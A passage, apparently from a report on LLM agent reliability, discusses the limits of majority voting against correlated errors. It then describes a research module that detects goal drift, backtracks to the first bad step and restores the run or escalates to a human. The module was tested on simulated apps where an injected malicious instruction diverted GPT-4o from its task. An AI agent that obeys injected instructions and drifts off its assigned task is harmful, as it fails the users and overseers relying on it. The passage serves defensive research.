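The last two conditions matter most for drift, because voting finds the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong one 60% of the time, requiring a three-vote margin lowers the chance of a correct result to 23%, and a ten-vote margin lowers it to below 2%. Voting can fail even when average accuracy is high. If the model is always wrong on 3% of steps and always right on the rest, its average accuracy is 97%, but the votes are unanimous every time and the 20-step run still succeeds only 54% of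 the time.

Meyerson and colleagues tested for shared errors by running 10,000 random steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. Even so, one step in the full run needed 18 votes. In two wrong answers among the published examples, the model misread the same list of disks and chose the same illegal move. These counted as different answers only because the resulting position was written differently in each, so the wrong vote was split.

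Voting could help the market-research agent's executor copy a growth figure from a page, but it can't choose between drafts, since no two will match. If the alias switches to a model that usually drops caveats, all the voters will start dropping them on the same day. Voters from different companies would help somewhat, though Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent ones.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, notes that the effort of coordinating agents can cancel out the benefit of dividing the task.

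### Going back to where a run went wrong

When prevention fails, a system can try to find the first bad step and restart from there. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues built a module for this in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (August 2026). They use "drift" to mean goal drift within a run.

The module starts at a step that an outside detector has marked as suspicious and works backwards. A small model decides whether each step served the original task. If a step did not, the module lists any changes that step made to outside systems and looks up the documentation to judge whether the changes can be reversed. Once it has found several steps in a row that did serve the task, the module either restores the conversation to a point before the trouble or calls a human.

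The researchers tested the module on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps such as email and music services. They inserted a malicious instruction that sent the agent, GPT-4o, off its task. In one test the instruction appeared only once. In the other it stayed in the environment, so the module also had to warn the restarted agent about it.

| 40 tasks per test | Instruction appears once | Instruction remains |
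|---|---|---|
| No malicious instruction | 35.3% | 42.5% |
| Instruction, no recovery | 0% | 0% |
| Recovery by the trained small model | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Recovery by GPT-4o | 32.5% | 45.0% |

Agents clearly do better with recovery than without it, but the smaller differences are unreliable. Without any malicious instruction, the same agent completed about 14 tasks in one test and 17 in the other. That gap is as large as the one between no attack and recovery by the small model. When the agent was the weaker GPT-4o mini and the malicious instruction remained, the small model restored only 7.5% of tasks, compared with 20% with no attack.

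The module doesn't undo changes the agent has made in the outside world. If there are any, even reversible ones, it hands the case to a person. El Hamraoui and colleagues leave automatic reversal to future work. The tests in the table covered only runs in which the agent read information without changing anything.

The market-research executor mostly reads, so restarting it would often be enough, provided someone also deletes any bad notes it stored in memory. But if the cause is a new model behind the alias, the executor will probably make the same mistake again unless the team restores the old version first. The harness should hold each report until every check has passed, including any against the original sources, because nobody can recall a report once a client has read it.
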